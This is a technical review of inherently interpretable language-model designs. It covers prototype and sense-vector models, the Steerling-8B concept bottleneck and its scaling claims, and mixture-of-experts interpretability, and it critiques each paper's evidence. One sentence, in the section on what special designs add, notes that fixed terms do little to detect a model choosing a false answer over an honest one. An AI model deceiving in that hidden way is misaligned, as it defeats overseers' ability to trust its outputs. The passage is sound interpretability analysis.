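PRISM's accuracy is always within 2.5 percentage points of the dense model's, and in one case slightly higher. But accuracy doesn't distinguish models of these sizes well. On WinoGrande, one of the seven tests, all ten models scored between 49.9% and 52.5%, where guessing would score 50%.

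The best result, at 1.6 billion parameters on FineWeb-Edu, may be partly due to extra tuning. *PRISM* (Ley and Adebayo, 2025), a post for the company Guide Labs, had reported a loss of 2.837 at this size, 4.1% above the dense model's 2.724. The later paper uses a stronger PRISM run but the same loss for the dense model. PRISM's smaller models also used different settings from this run, so the narrower gap isn't good evidence that the difference in loss shrinks with scale.

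Longer training runs measure more directly how much extra compute PRISM needs to match the dense model. On the Nemotron data, PRISM needed between 40 and 50 billion tokens to reach the perplexity that the dense model reached with 10 billion, a compute multiplier of four to five. On FineWeb-Edu, 20 billion tokens were more than enough, so the multiplier was below two. Both figures may be somewhat high, because developers would normally use some of the extra compute to train a larger model. The prototype layer adds only 1.7% to the parameters at the largest size and slows training by less than 3%, so nearly all of the extra compute is needed to offset PRISM's higher loss.

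*Prototype Transformer* (Yordanov, Forasassi and colleagues, 2026) replaces attention with 32 prototypes in each layer. Each prototype keeps a running average of the earlier text that resembles it, and later positions read from these averages. The largest version had a perplexity of 29.5, against 25.8 for a similar transformer with ordinary attention, so its loss was 4.1% higher. Each layer still has an ordinary MLP, so the output is not an exact sum over prototypes.

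### Where the weights come from

The main objection to all these designs is that the sum shows which vectors a model used but not why. In Hewitt and colleagues' largest Backpack, the transformer that computes the weights holds 73% of the parameters, and nothing in the design explains how that transformer works. In PRISM, an entire ordinary transformer produces z before any prototype is used. Ley and colleagues acknowledge that the prototypes expose only the final stage, after z, and suggest adding prototypes to earlier layers.

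This gap can make the attributions misleading. Suppose texts A and B in the "science" example differ by one word, and changing that word cuts the contribution of "science" from 1.44 to 0.2. The whole drop appears in the attribution to "science", while the word that caused it may have an attribution near zero. Negation could easily work this way. In "the film was not good", the word "not" might add little to any logit itself but change the weights on every sense of "good". Deleting "not" from the text would then have a far larger effect than its attribution suggests, because a Backpack's attributions predict the effect of deleting a sense vector, not of deleting a word from the prompt.

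Hewitt and colleagues raise the possibility that a sufficiently powerful network with enough independent sense vectors could use them as arbitrary building blocks, whatever the words mean. This would be worse for interpretation, because the sum would still be exact but the credit assigned to each vector would reflect whichever combination happened to produce the right total. Asked whether Backpacks are inherently interpretable, they answer, "No, but we believe no architecture is."

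*TensorLens* strengthens the objection because it gets a similar sum from an ordinary, unmodified transformer. Like Golden's method, it freezes the model's nonlinear steps for one input. It then combines all the layers into a single array that links every number in the input embeddings to every number in the output. Applying a token's output weights gives one contribution per input word, and these add up to the token's logit, apart from a constant for the biases. For 128 tokens with vectors of 768 numbers, the array has about 9.7 billion entries. The researchers tested no model above about a billion parameters.

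Tests suggest that the contributions are informative for some models. Masking the words with the largest contributions changed BERT's final vector more than masking the words ranked highest by attention patterns. The results were less conclusive for models that generate text.

Exact credit of this kind isn't unique, however, for the same reason that a bilinear layer's output can be divided between its two inputs in more than one way. If a neuron multiplies a signal from "not" by one from "good", all the credit goes to whichever signal isn't held fixed. *TensorLens* acknowledges that it chose its way of splitting activation functions for simplicity. Treating a Backpack's weights as fixed and crediting only the sense vectors is a similar choice, but it is part of the model's design and matches an edit that someone can make.

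### What the special designs add

Per-input exactness alone does not justify the accuracy that B-cos models lose. These models also remove the leftover constant, and training makes their attributions more concentrated and easier to read. Whether these benefits justify losing up to four points of accuracy depends on the task, and nobody has measured the loss for text generation.

Backpacks and PRISM have terms that stay the same from one input to the next, which freezing can't provide. The arrays in *TensorLens* change with every text. To test how well these arrays carry over to new texts, *TensorLens* averaged those from three examples of a relation, such as the one between a job and its usual workplace. On most relations, the average array predicted the model's answers for new examples better than an earlier linear method did, but on some its accuracy was close to chance. The sense vectors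 of "MacBook", by contrast, are the same in every text, so people can inspect, label and edit them once.

Some of this benefit may be available without training a new model. Ley and colleagues added prototypes to a dense TinyStories model that was already trained. The prototypes supplied 60 to 72% of the support for the correct next token, compared with 94% in a model trained with prototypes from the start, and the losses were nearly equal. A developer might accept this lower share to avoid a new training run.

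Fixed terms are most useful for control, such as changing what a word contributes or suppressing a topic. They are much less useful for detecting deception by a model, because any choice between an honest answer and a false one would take place in the transformer that sets the weights. The sum would show only the vectors used to write the answer.

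## Steerling-8B and its layer of named concepts

A concept bottleneck is a layer that describes each input as a list of concepts that people named before training, and the model has to predict from that list. Sense vectors and prototypes, by contrast, are labelled after training, based on which tokens they favour. A bird classifier with a concept bottleneck might estimate whether a bird has red wings and a long beak, then use those estimates to add up a weighted score for each species. Its training data must be labelled with both concepts and species, because the loss penalises mistakes in both.

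Researchers introduced the design for classifiers in 2020. No list of concepts covers everything that matters in general text, so later versions for generative models added a second set of concepts that the model learns itself and nobody names in advance. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) describe Steerling-8B, an 8-billion-parameter language model of this kind, in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*. They work for Guide Labs, which offers the model through a product called Clarity and so has a commercial interest in the results.

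Steerling-8B is a diffusion language model. It fills in masked tokens in any order within blocks of 64, instead of always predicting the next token. The concept layer doesn't depend on diffusion, and Guide Labs also tested it in models that predict the next token.

### One vector in three parts

Before applying the output weights, Steerling-8B splits the transformer's final vector, h, into three parts:

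h = Σ_i k_i·K_i + Σ_j u_j·U_j + ε

K_i is a fixed vector for named concept i. Its activation, k_i, is a number between 0 and 1 that a small network calculates from h. U_j and u_j are the corresponding vector and activation for unnamed concept j. The last term, ε, is the unexplained remainder of h after subtracting the other two parts. Applying the output weights to each part splits every logit in the same way.

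The model has 33,732 named concepts and 101,196 unnamed ones. Late in training, Guide Labs limited it to 32 named and 128 unnamed concepts at each position, so each logit is the sum of at most 160 concept terms plus the remainder. Each concept has a fixed score for every vocabulary token, which anyone can read from the weights. But the concepts' activations change with the input, so the full sum is exact only for a given input.

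### Where the names come from

Madsen and colleagues found no existing list of concepts broad enough for general text, so they built one with a system they call Atlas:

1. A language model read 44 million short passages of web text, academic writing, mathematics and code, and wrote 10 to 15 tags for each. This produced 14 million different tags.
2. A clustering program sorted the tags into 80,000 groups. The researchers discarded incoherent groups, had a language model name the others, and merged near-duplicates. Together with a few short lists of labels for things like tone, this gave the 33,732 concepts.
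3. A smaller model learned to assign the concepts to passages, then labelled the roughly 11 billion passages in the training data.

They also checked whether the concepts made sense to people. Nine annotators saw only the words most typical of a concept and tried to name it. They judged that the words formed a recognisable concept in 55% of their responses and were incoherent in 17%. In a later blind test on 34 concepts, people rated how well different names fitted the words, on a scale from 1 to 5. The Atlas names averaged 3.98, names written by other annotators 3.50, and names taken from similar but different concepts 2.72 at best.

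The Atlas names are therefore good descriptions of their word lists, but the test did not involve Steerling-8B, so it can't show that a concept's vector in the trained model matches its name. The labels in the training data are also noisier than the names. When a language model rated the labels' relevance to new passages from 1 to 5, the average was 2.94, just below the 3 that means "moderately present".

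### What training rewards

Steerling-8B learns from four losses at once:

- The prediction loss rewards the model for giving masked tokens a high probability.
- The concept loss compares the named concepts' activations with the labels. A label covers a whole passage and doesn't specify a token, so the program calculates the probability that the concept occurs at least once. If the activations at three tokens are 0.5, 0.5 and 0.2, this is 1 − 0.5×0.5×0.8 = 0.8.
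- The reconstruction loss trains the unnamed concepts to reproduce whatever the correct named concepts leave out of h, which shrinks the remainder.
- The independence loss penalises correlation between the named and unnamed parts, so that they carry different information.

Training also randomly drops some of the remainder so that the model relies on it less. Because the model's estimates of the named concepts are poor at first, training often replaces them with the correct labels.

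### Five conditions for a faithful attribution

Madsen and colleagues set out five conditions for trusting an attribution:

- **Nativeness:** the parts that receive credit belong to the computation that produces the output.
- **Agreement:** the attribution predicts the effect of an intervention to within a stated tolerance.
- **Validity:** the intervention puts the model in a state that its training covered.
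- **Interpretation:** the description of each part is accurate.
- **Coverage:** the parts account for at least a stated share of the output, and the explanation reports the rest.

Nativeness, agreement and validity concern cause and effect, while interpretation and coverage concern meaning. An attribution can meet some of these five conditions and fail others. The researchers consider a model that meets all five interpretable only for certain questions and interventions, and they do not claim that people can understand the whole model.

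Steerling-8B is a diffusion model mainly because its developers wanted valid measurements of how much each word in the prompt matters. One way to measure this is to blank out a word and see how the output changes. Most language models were never trained on blanks, so their response to one may mean little, but Steerling-8B was trained on masked tokens throughout. However, it scores input words with Integrated Gradients, which also runs the model on blends of the mask and the real word, and training contains no such blends. Bilodeau and colleagues' impossibility theorem also covers Integrated Gradients, even when the model was trained on the blank.

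The model can also retrieve training passages that resemble its output. Madsen and colleagues state that these passages are similar to the output but did not necessarily influence it. They say the similarity should come from the model's own representations, but their index contains vectors from a separate embedding model, and a small network translates between those vectors and the model's representations.

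### An identity that any concepts would satisfy

As in PRISM, the remainder makes the sum exact whatever the concepts are. This exactness is therefore no evidence that the concepts are well chosen, even though the paper's tolerance of zero for an additive bottleneck makes agreement look perfect. In the earlier example, the output weights are (2, 1) and the logit is 4.2. The table splits that logit using well-chosen concepts and then using arbitrary vectors.

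| Part | Well-chosen concepts | Share of logit | Arbitrary vectors | Share of logit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Named | (0.8, 1) | 2.6 | (−1, 0.2) | −1.8 |
| Unnamed | (0.4, 0.5) | 1.3 | (0.3, −0.7) | −0.1 |
| Remainder | (0.1, 0.1) | 0.3 | (2, 2.1) | 6.1 |
| Total | (1.3, 1.6) | 4.2 | (1.3, 1.6) | 4.2 |

Both splits are exact. The concept layer subtracts the concepts from h and then adds them back, so deleting it from the finished model would not change any of the model's ordinary outputs. The decomposition is therefore native to the model only in a weak sense. Any value the split has comes from training, which can shape h so that the remainder is small and the concepts are meaningful.

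Guide Labs' first published design, described in *Scaling Interpretable Language Models to 8 Billion Parameters* (Ismail, Nguyen and Adebayo, 2025), had no remainder. It rebuilt h from the concepts alone, so the model could not bypass them. Madsen and colleagues later compared versions with and without the remainder in a model with a 1.5-billion-parameter transformer. Without the remainder, loss was well above the other version's from the start and stayed higher. Accuracy on HellaSwag, which tests whether a model can choose the most sensible ending to a passage, levelled off at about 31%, compared with 36% with the remainder. Madsen and colleagues therefore kept the remainder, but they did not know how the gap would change in larger models.

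They measure how much the concepts contribute to a logit by adding the sizes of the named and unnamed contributions, ignoring signs, and dividing by the total size of all three parts. In the table, this gives 93% for the well-chosen concepts and 24% for the arbitrary vectors. For Steerling-8B it gives 87.6%, or 89.3% after further training to follow instructions. Guide Labs' *Steerling-8B* (2026), the post that announced the model, reports that deleting the remainder from the trained model had only a small effect on several benchmarks. This is consistent with the earlier experiment, because a model trained with a remainder that sometimes drops out can learn to work without it, while a model that never had one must learn everything through the concepts.

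So the remainder does not contribute most of the output. But it is easy to read too much into the figure of 0.876, because it counts the unnamed concepts as explained and ignores cancellation. If the named concepts contribute 10 to a logit, the unnamed ones −9 and the remainder 1, the concepts are credited with 95%, although the remainder supplies half of the final logit of 2.

In an outside test, *The Standard Interpretable Model* (Barbiero, De Felice and colleagues, 2026) compared the directions in which small changes alter Steerling-8B's final vector with the directions in which they alter its named concepts. About 500 named concepts, or 1.5% of the total, covered nearly all of the directions that mattered. This is far more than the limit of 32 at each position, so the test may have run without that limit. The test also left out the unnamed concepts, so it doesn't measure how much the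 model depends on them. Predictions got worse when the researchers allowed only 16 concepts, a number that a person could plausibly read.

### Editing a concept

As with PRISM's prototypes, deleting a concept changes the logit by exactly that concept's attribution only if the program holds the remainder fixed.

To make the model write about a concept, Guide Labs mostly uses another method, which adds the concept's vector to the residual stream at every layer from a chosen one onwards. Later layers can respond to the addition, so the attribution no longer predicts the result. Madsen and colleagues had a language model rate the generated text from 0 to 2 on how clearly it expressed the concept and, separately, on how well it read. They combined the two ratings using the harmonic mean, which is low if either rating is low.

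| Method | Concept | Quality | Harmonic mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naming the concept in the prompt, after pretraining | 0.91 | 1.59 | 1.16 |
| Steering, after pretraining | 1.07 | 0.97 | 1.02 |
| Steering, after mid-training | 1.25 | 1.06 | 1.15 |

After pretraining, about a third of the concepts did not become active however strongly the program pushed them, because the model had never been trained on this kind of edit. Guide Labs then added short periods of training on edited streams to mid-training, which covered a further 150 billion tokens from a different mix of text. This raised both ratings, but the final score only equalled what a simple prompt had achieved with the earlier model, so the built-in concepts have not yet made the model easier to direct than prompting does.

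### Concept leakage and the layers below

Concept leakage occurs when a concept's activation carries information that its name doesn't cover. Suppose the activation of "sports" is 0.71 when a passage is about a man and 0.74 when it is about a woman. The rest of the model could use that difference. The attribution to "sports" would still be numerically correct and would still predict the effect of deleting the concept, but it would mislead anyone who took it to be about sports alone. Training on prediction loss encourages leakage because any useful information in the activations can lower the loss, whatever the concept is called.

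Replacing the activations with the correct labels during training helps because a label can't carry extra information. Madsen and colleagues tested the effect of ending this replacement early. A language model rated, from 1 to 5, how well the tokens that each concept favours match its name. The average rating stalled near 2.6 when the share of replaced activations fell to zero, but rose to about 3.7 when the share stayed at half. For Steerling-8B, they kept the share at half during pretraining and reduced it to zero only in mid-training, after which the rating was 3.77.

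This rating does not measure leakage directly, because it is based on which tokens a concept favours, not on what its activation encodes. The independence loss doesn't measure leakage either, because it detects only linear overlap between the named and unnamed parts. That loss rose from 1.55 to 2.86 when Guide Labs trained the model to follow instructions.

The concept loss of 0.002 is weak evidence that the model detects concepts well, because it is an average over 33,732 concepts, nearly all of which are absent from any given passage. If a passage has eight labels, about the number the labelling model assigned in tests, a detector that ignored the text and gave every concept the same tiny probability would have a loss of about 0.0022. The area under the ROC curve, which Guide Labs reports as 96.2%, is better evidence. It means that when one example contains a concept and another doesn't,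 the model almost always gives the first a higher activation.

Even with no leakage, the concepts describe only the end of the computation, as in Backpacks and PRISM. The 32 transformer layers that produce h hold nearly all of the model's parameters and remain unexplained. Ismail and colleagues address this by applying Integrated Gradients to a concept's activation. The resulting scores measure how sensitive the activation is to each input word, but they do not describe the steps in between.

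### The scaling study

The paper's strongest claim is that the concept layer reduces capability by a small, fixed amount, regardless of model size. Madsen and colleagues tested this with next-token and diffusion models, each with and without the concept layer. For each of these four families, they chose four computation budgets, which included the concept layer's own computation, and trained models of several sizes at each budget. They then fitted a curve to the lowest loss reached at each budget.

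The computing budgets they list for the study span less than the three orders of magnitude they describe. Budgets for models without the concept layer run from 6 × 10^18 to 10^20 operations, a 17-fold range, and those for models with it run from 10^19 to about 3.1 × 10^20, a 31-fold range. Steerling-8B used nearly 250 times as much computation as the largest of these budgets, but it has no counterpart without the concept layer.

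The table gives the fitted exponent and loss floor for each family, with 90% intervals.

| Family | Exponent | Range | Floor | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Next-token | −0.060 | −0.062 to −0.058 | 1.86 | 1.52 to 1.93 |
| Next-token with concepts | −0.070 | −0.072 to −0.067 | 1.19 | 0.49 to 1.59 |
| Diffusion | −0.053 | −0.057 to −0.049 | 2.66 | 1.95 to 2.84 |
| Diffusion with concepts | −0.072 | −0.075 to −0.069 | 1.94 | 0.14 to 2.47 |

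In both pairs of models in the table, loss falls faster as computation increases with the concept layer than without it, and the ranges don't overlap. This doesn't support Guide Labs' *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026), the company's summary of the paper, which says that the models with concepts have the same slope as the others and a small constant gap. Each tenfold increase in computation would change the ratio of the two losses by about 2% for next-token models and 4 to 5% for diffusion models, in favour of the models with concepts. If these trends continued, the models with concepts would eventually overtake the ordinary ones. Their estimated loss floors are also lower, although the concept layer gives the model no new information about the text.

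Madsen and colleagues offer a more believable explanation, that every model has the same library of concepts, whatever its size. The concept layer makes up 89% of all parameters when the transformer has about 10 million, but only 4% when it has 8 billion. The layer therefore holds back the smallest models most, which makes the improvement with scale look steeper than it is. For this reason, the researchers also started the models with concepts at a higher budget, so the two halves of each pair cover different budget ranges.

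The study is decent evidence that the penalty did not grow over the range it covers. It can't establish that the penalty is fixed, because a bias against small models could hide a penalty that grows with size. Each curve is also based on only four compute budgets, and the floors, which matter most for extrapolation, are very uncertain. The recommended model size is unclear too, because for diffusion models with concepts, the paper's appendix gives the exponent relating the best size to compute as 0.686 in the text and 0.503 in a table.

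Steerling-8B gives one check on the extrapolation. The fit with a floor predicted a loss of 2.61, and the model reached 2.72. A straight line on logarithmic axes would have been much further off, at 2.25. But under the usual scaling exponents, a gap of 0.11 at this loss corresponds to 1.9 to 2.3 times the computation. With an error that large, the forecast can't show whether a concept layer adds no computation or doubles what a model needs.

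The layer's share of parameters would fall below 1% in the largest current models if the library stayed at its present size, but Guide Labs hopes to reach millions of concepts. Each named concept in Steerling-8B uses two vectors of 4,096 numbers, so a million named concepts would add about 8.2 billion parameters and double the size of the model. Guide Labs would have to compress them, as it already does for the unnamed concepts.

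The paper also reports that all four of its interpretability measures improved with more computation: concept loss, independence, the concepts' share of the logits, and the match between concepts' names and their favoured tokens. The trends are noisy, and computation alone explained only 50 to 75% of the variation between models. The forecasts also depended on the fitting method. For the independence loss, where lower is better, one fit predicted 2.16 for Steerling-8B and another 0.62, while the measured value was 1.55.

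### Steerling-8B against other models

Guide Labs also compares Steerling-8B with open models of similar size, which other organisations trained with 2 to 16 times as much computation. This comparison is separate from the scaling study because these models differ from Steerling-8B in much more than the concept layer. The first average in the table is Guide Labs' reported average for seven benchmarks, and the second leaves out the two mathematics tests.

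| Model | Computation relative to Steerling-8B | Average of seven | Average without mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steerling-8B | 1 | 51.6 | 61.8 |
| Llama 2 7B | 2 | 48.2 | 64.0 |
| DeepSeek 7B | 2 | 49.3 | 64.3 |
| LLaDA 8B | 2 | 61.8 | 66.1 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 4 | 67.3 | 76.9 |
| Gemma 1 7B | 5 | 60.4 | 70.4 |
| Llama 3 8B | 16 | 60.0 | 71.1 |

Guide Labs says Steerling-8B comes within about 10% of these models on average, which is roughly right. It scores 11% below their combined average of 57.8 and 23% below the best of them. The company also says it beats the models trained with comparable budgets. It does beat Llama 2 and DeepSeek, but only because of its scores on the two mathematics tests, and it comes last when those are left out. LLaDA, the only other diffusion model in the table, used about as much computation as Llama 2 and DeepSeek and scored 10 points higher than Steerling-8B.

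Training data explains much of the pattern. Steerling-8B scored 14.0% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, before mid-training added more mathematics and code, and 44.4% afterwards. Llama 2 scored 13.1%. Other decisions unrelated to concepts probably lowered Steerling-8B's results. Heavy masking of the text late in pretraining cut its score on MMLU, a broad knowledge test, by about a quarter from its peak, and mid-training had to make up the loss. The benchmarks show that a model with a concept layer can be reasonably capable, but they don't measure how much better the same model would have been without one.

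### Is the trade-off avoidable?

Barbiero and colleagues go further than Guide Labs and call the trade-off between accuracy and interpretability "an artefact of model design". Their Standard Interpretable Model is a theory for deriving interpretable designs from assumptions about their users. The two projects are not fully independent, since Madsen and colleagues thank Barbiero for feedback on their paper.

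The theory starts from three requirements. The model's concepts must mean what the user takes them to mean, the output must depend only on those concepts, and the model must combine them in a way the user can follow, such as a weighted sum. Barbiero and colleagues accept that these requirements can reduce accuracy. The model calculates its concepts from the input, so they can't contain more information about the right answer than the input does, and they usually contain less. To recover the missing information, the researchers add a remainder that follows two rules:

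- **Isolation:** the remainder must not affect how the concept part learns. The concept part trains on its own loss, and the remainder learns to correct its errors. Switching off the remainder after training then gives the same concept model as training it alone.
- **Consistency:** editing a concept must change the output by the same amount with the remainder as without it.

Suppose the concept part gives a token a logit of 3 and the remainder adds 1.2, for a total of 4.2. If an edit lowers the concept part by 0.5, consistency requires the total to fall to 3.7. Isolation keeps the remainder from taking over predictions that the concepts could have made, which may happen when both parts train together and the remainder learns faster.

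To test the idea, the researchers trained small language models on TinyStories, with 623 concepts and a vocabulary of 2,000 tokens. The concepts-only model had more than ten times the perplexity of an ordinary model, so its loss was at least 2.3 higher. Adding a remainder closed most of the gap, both in their own design and a small imitation of Steerling-8B. In the abstract, the researchers make the stronger claim that models built on the theory match ordinary ones with no compromise on interpretability.

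This evidence does not support the claim that the trade-off is avoidable. Only the concept part meets all three requirements, and it predicts very badly alone. The model regains its capability through a remainder that nobody has interpreted. Isolation makes this dependence measurable, because deleting the remainder should raise the model's perplexity to the concept part's much higher level. The trade-off now appears in the size of the remainder instead of the loss of the whole model. A larger set of concepts might shrink the remainder, but 623 concepts left most of the prediction to it even for simple children's stories.

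## Models divided into experts by routing

Most of the designs so far reduce what a model can do with a given amount of computation. A mixture of experts (MoE) usually increases it, and developers adopted the design for that reason, not for interpretability. It replaces each MLP with many smaller MLPs, called experts, and a router that picks a few of them for each token. Ye, Yuan and Sharkey (2026), in *Polysemantic Experts, Monosemantic Paths*, note that the ten models with published designs that ranked highest on Artificial Analysis, a model comparison site, were all MoEs. An MoE layer's output is an exact sum over the experts that ran, so these models can already be split in one more way than a dense model can.

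### A weighted sum of experts

The output of an MoE layer is

y = Σ_i g_i(x) · E_i(x)

Here x is the layer's input, E_i(x) is the output of expert i, and the sum covers only the experts that the router picked. The router multiplies x by a matrix to give every expert a score and keeps the highest few. A softmax turns their scores into the weights g_i. (Some models apply the softmax before picking.)

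Suppose a router picks two experts out of three, and a token has output weights (2, 1).

| Expert | Router score | Weight | Expert's output | Contribution to the logit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.1 | 0.75 | (1, 2) | 0.75 × 4 = 3 |
| B | 1.0 | 0.25 | (2, −2) | 0.25 × 2 = 0.5 |
| C | 0.9 | 0 | not computed | 0 |

The layer adds 3.5 to the logit (ignoring normalisation), and the two contributions are exact for this input. Setting A's output to zero after the router has chosen lowers the logit by exactly 3. If A is blocked before the router chooses, the router picks B and C instead, with weights of about 0.52 and 0.48. If C's output is (1, 1.5), the layer then adds 2.7, so blocking A lowers the logit by only 0.8, even though A's contribution was 3.

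The sum doesn't show why the router chose A and B or how each of them computed its output. An expert is usually an ordinary gated MLP. Gao and colleagues at OpenAI point out that almost all of its weights are nonzero, unlike those of their sparse models.

### Monet and its 262,144 experts

If a layer has far fewer experts than the text has topics, each expert has to cover several. Park, Ahn and colleagues (2025) tried to avoid this in *Monet* by giving every layer 262,144 experts. Storing that many separately takes too much memory. A million experts in PEER, an earlier design with one neuron per expert, would need 4.3 billion parameters per layer at a stream width of 2,048.

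Monet builds its experts from shared halves. In one version, each layer stores 512 first halves and 512 second halves, and any first half can join any second half:

E_ij(x) = V_j · σ(U_i · x)

U_i is the first half's matrix, V_j is the second half's, σ is the activation function, and the formula leaves out biases. The router scores the two sets of halves separately, and an expert's weight is the product of its halves' weights. If two first halves have weights of 0.6 and 0.4 and two second halves have 0.7 and 0.3, four experts run, with weights of 0.42, 0.18, 0.28 and 0.12. A single set of router scores can't choose the first and last of these experts without also choosing the middle two. One-layer attention models have the same limitation, which made them predict "keep … in bay". Monet reduces the problem by adding up several sets of scores.

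The other version, which splits each expert into a left and a right half, scored better. The table compares it with dense models in the style of Meta's LLaMA, trained on the same 100 billion tokens. Scores are averages over eight benchmarks, first with no worked examples in the prompt and then with five.

| Dense model's parameters | Monet's parameters | Dense, no examples | Monet, no examples | Dense, five examples | Monet, five examples |
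|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 770 million | 850 million | 46.3% | 45.3% | 49.2% | 48.5% |
| 1.3 billion | 1.4 billion | 48.4% | 47.8% | 51.8% | 51.0% |
| 3.8 billion | 4.1 billion | 52.0% | 51.1% | 56.7% | 55.0% |

Park and colleagues call this competitive, and the gaps are small. But Monet scores lower in every row despite having 8 to 10% more parameters. Interpolating between the dense models' scores suggests that the two larger Monets need 1.3 to 1.6 times as many parameters as a dense model that does equally well. They also need more computation by roughly the same factor, because Monet doesn't skip unused experts. The experts used vary too much from token to token for hardware to exploit, so the program runs every half for every token and multiplies most of the results by zero.

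Park and colleagues support their claim of interpretability with examples and deletions, but give no overall score. Some of the examples are good, such as one expert that responds to "Bay" in "Bayesian" and another that responds to "Bay" in "Bay Area". But in seven of the ten passages shown for the second expert, the active word is "Water", in names like "San Diego County Water Authority". They also had a chat version of the model describe its own experts. It gave four descriptions of an expert that responds to "cartilage". None of them used the word, and one described a thin, transparent membrane that covers an organ.

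The deletion experiments are more convincing. In a version of Monet trained on code, removing the experts that the router used mainly for Python lowered the share of Python problems solved within 100 attempts by 30.6 points, while the average for five other languages fell by 1.1 points. In a general model, removing the 4.1% of experts most associated with toxic text cut a standard toxicity score from 0.795 to 0.657 and left the benchmark average at 47.8%. These results show that Monet keeps some kinds of knowledge apart. But the deletions removed large groups of experts, so they don't establish that a single expert has a single meaning.

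### MoE-X and its sparse neurons

MoE-X keeps a few large experts and tries to make their neurons readable. Yang, Venhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Mixture of Experts Made Intrinsically Interpretable*, start from the fact that an MoE layer equals one very wide MLP. Let z_j be the activations of expert j's neurons and W_j the matrix of vectors they write. Then

y = Σ_j g_j · W_j · z_j = W · z

where W puts all the experts' matrices side by side and z stacks their activations, each multiplied by its expert's weight. With eight experts of 2,048 neurons, the wide layer has 16,384 neurons, and at most 4,096 can be active if the router picks two experts. The output is an exact sum of fixed vectors, one for each active neuron.

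Yang and colleagues made two changes to shorten this sum. First, they used ReLU in the experts. In a model trained on chess, this cut the average number of active neurons from about 4,091 to 166. Second, they replaced the usual router with one that picks the experts it expects to have the fewest active neurons:

1. It treats an expert's weights as random draws from normal distributions, with means and variances calculated from the real weights.
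2. For a given input, this yields a mean μ and a standard deviation σ for the neurons' pre-activations.
3. The expected share of active neurons is then Φ(μ/σ), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution.

If μ/σ is −1 for one expert and 0 for another, the router estimates that 16% of the first expert's neurons (about 325) and half of the second's (1,024) will be active, so it ranks the first higher. This rule is easy to follow, but it doesn't explain what the chosen expert does.

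The main test used eight-layer models trained to predict the moves in 16 million online chess games. The state of the board provides a known answer to what a neuron might represent. Coverage measures how well the best single neuron detects each property of the board, averaged over properties. It uses F1, a score from 0 to 1 that drops with false alarms and misses. Reconstruction measures how well the neurons together recover the board. All the models used the same number of parameters per token.

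| Model | Loss | Coverage | Reconstruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dense (GPT-2 style) | 0.213 | 0.356 | 0.608 |
| Ordinary MoE (Switch Transformer) | 0.212 | 0.424 | 0.734 |
| MoE-X | 0.211 | 0.428 | 0.840 |
| Monet, first and second halves | 0.210 | 0.312 | 0.528 |
| Monet, left and right halves | 0.212 | 0.283 | 0.482 |

Nearly all of the gain in coverage comes from using an MoE at all. ReLU experts account for most of the further gain in reconstruction, since they reach 0.829 with an ordinary router. The special router, the most original part of the design, adds the least, only 0.011. MoE-X started from the weights of a trained dense model, so its tiny advantage in loss may reflect extra training.

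Monet did worse than the plain dense model on both measures. Yang and colleagues suspect that building experts from shared halves ties the experts' weights together. Their result doesn't refute Monet's examples, because they scored neurons, while Park and colleagues interpret whole experts.

On web text, MoE-X had a perplexity of 19.4 against 22.8 for GPT-2 Small, and 14.8 against 17.2 for GPT-2 Medium. But MoE-X also used more parameters per token, 180 million against 124 million at the small size and 555 million against 354 million at the medium size. A fairer comparison is with the ordinary MoE, which did better than MoE-X at the small size (18.4) and worse at the medium size (15.4), so MoE-X's changes to the ordinary design had no consistent effect on capability.

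Yang and colleagues scored interpretability on text by having a language model describe 1,000 random neurons and testing the descriptions on other passages, much as Korznikov and colleagues did. The small MoE-X scored as well as a sparse autoencoder trained on GPT-2 Small, and the medium one scored higher. Running GPT-2 Small through the autoencoder raised its perplexity to 31.6, a drop in performance that MoE-X avoids.

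### Do ordinary experts specialise?

The chess results suggest that ordinary MoEs may be easier to interpret without any redesign. One possible reason is that they use less superposition, meaning that fewer features share the same units. Chaudhari, Nuer and Thorstenson (2025), in *Sparsity and Superposition in Mixture of Experts*, tested this in toy models that compress a list of features and then reconstruct it. With equal total parameters, the MoEs packed fewer features into each dimension than the dense model did, and fewer still with more experts. Their reconstruction losses were about 0.03 to 0.08 higher, although the gap shrank with more experts. The dense model did better because it used superposition. The abstract's suggestion that interpretability need not reduce performance is therefore optimistic, at least when total parameters are equal.

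Herbst, Wermter and Lee (2026), in *The Expert Strikes Back*, looked for the same effect in 12 real models. They trained small classifiers to detect 58 concepts, such as parts of speech and elements of code, from only a few neurons. In MoEs, one neuron was often nearly enough to detect a concept, while dense models required several. The advantage was larger in MoEs that use a smaller share of their experts for each token. OLMoE, which uses about one billion parameters per token, did better on this test than a seven-billion-parameter dense model from the same family.

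However, the method favours MoEs. For each concept, Herbst and colleagues searched every expert in every layer and kept the best one. They tested each expert only on tokens that the router had sent to it, so the router had already done part of the detection. This filtering can also unbalance the sample. If 90% of the tokens that reach an expert contain the concept, a classifier that always predicts the concept has an F1 of 0.95.

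They also had a language model label hundreds of whole experts, and most labels predicted the expert's activity with an F1 above 0.8. One expert closes brackets in LaTeX, a typesetting language, and another continues patents and legal documents. To check the labels, they wrote new sentences, each meant for one of 30 experts in OLMoE. The router usually chose the expected expert, and left it out of 80% of the sentences meant for other experts. Only the first result is informative, because OLMoE uses 8 of its 64 experts per token, so a random choice would leave out a given expert 87.5% of the time.

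In *RouterInterp*, Lasy, Cai and Ayonrinde (2026) reached nearly the opposite conclusion. For each expert in one layer of OLMoE and one layer of OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, they found the 20 sparse-autoencoder features that best predicted when the router would choose it, then sorted the features into about 50 groups by meaning. An expert's features fell into an average of 10.8 groups in OLMoE and 11.3 in gpt-oss-20b, compared with about 17 for random features and one for an expert with a single specialty. Experts are thus more coherent than chance, but far from having a single subject. One expert, for example, handled both C preprocessor commands and herbs and spices.

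Lasy and colleagues also retested the labelling method on a harder test. Herbst and colleagues had used equal numbers of positive and negative examples and taken the positives from the expert's strongest activity. A label that fits every example gets an F1 of 0.67 when half the examples are positive, but only 0.26 when 15% are, which is close to how often a router picks a given expert. With 15% positives, the earlier method scored 0.31 on OLMoE and 0.38 on gpt-oss-20b, while labels built from lists of autoencoder features scored 0.60 and 0.49. So describing an ordinary expert well requires the kind of approximate tool that built-in interpretability was supposed to replace, and the descriptions are still often wrong.

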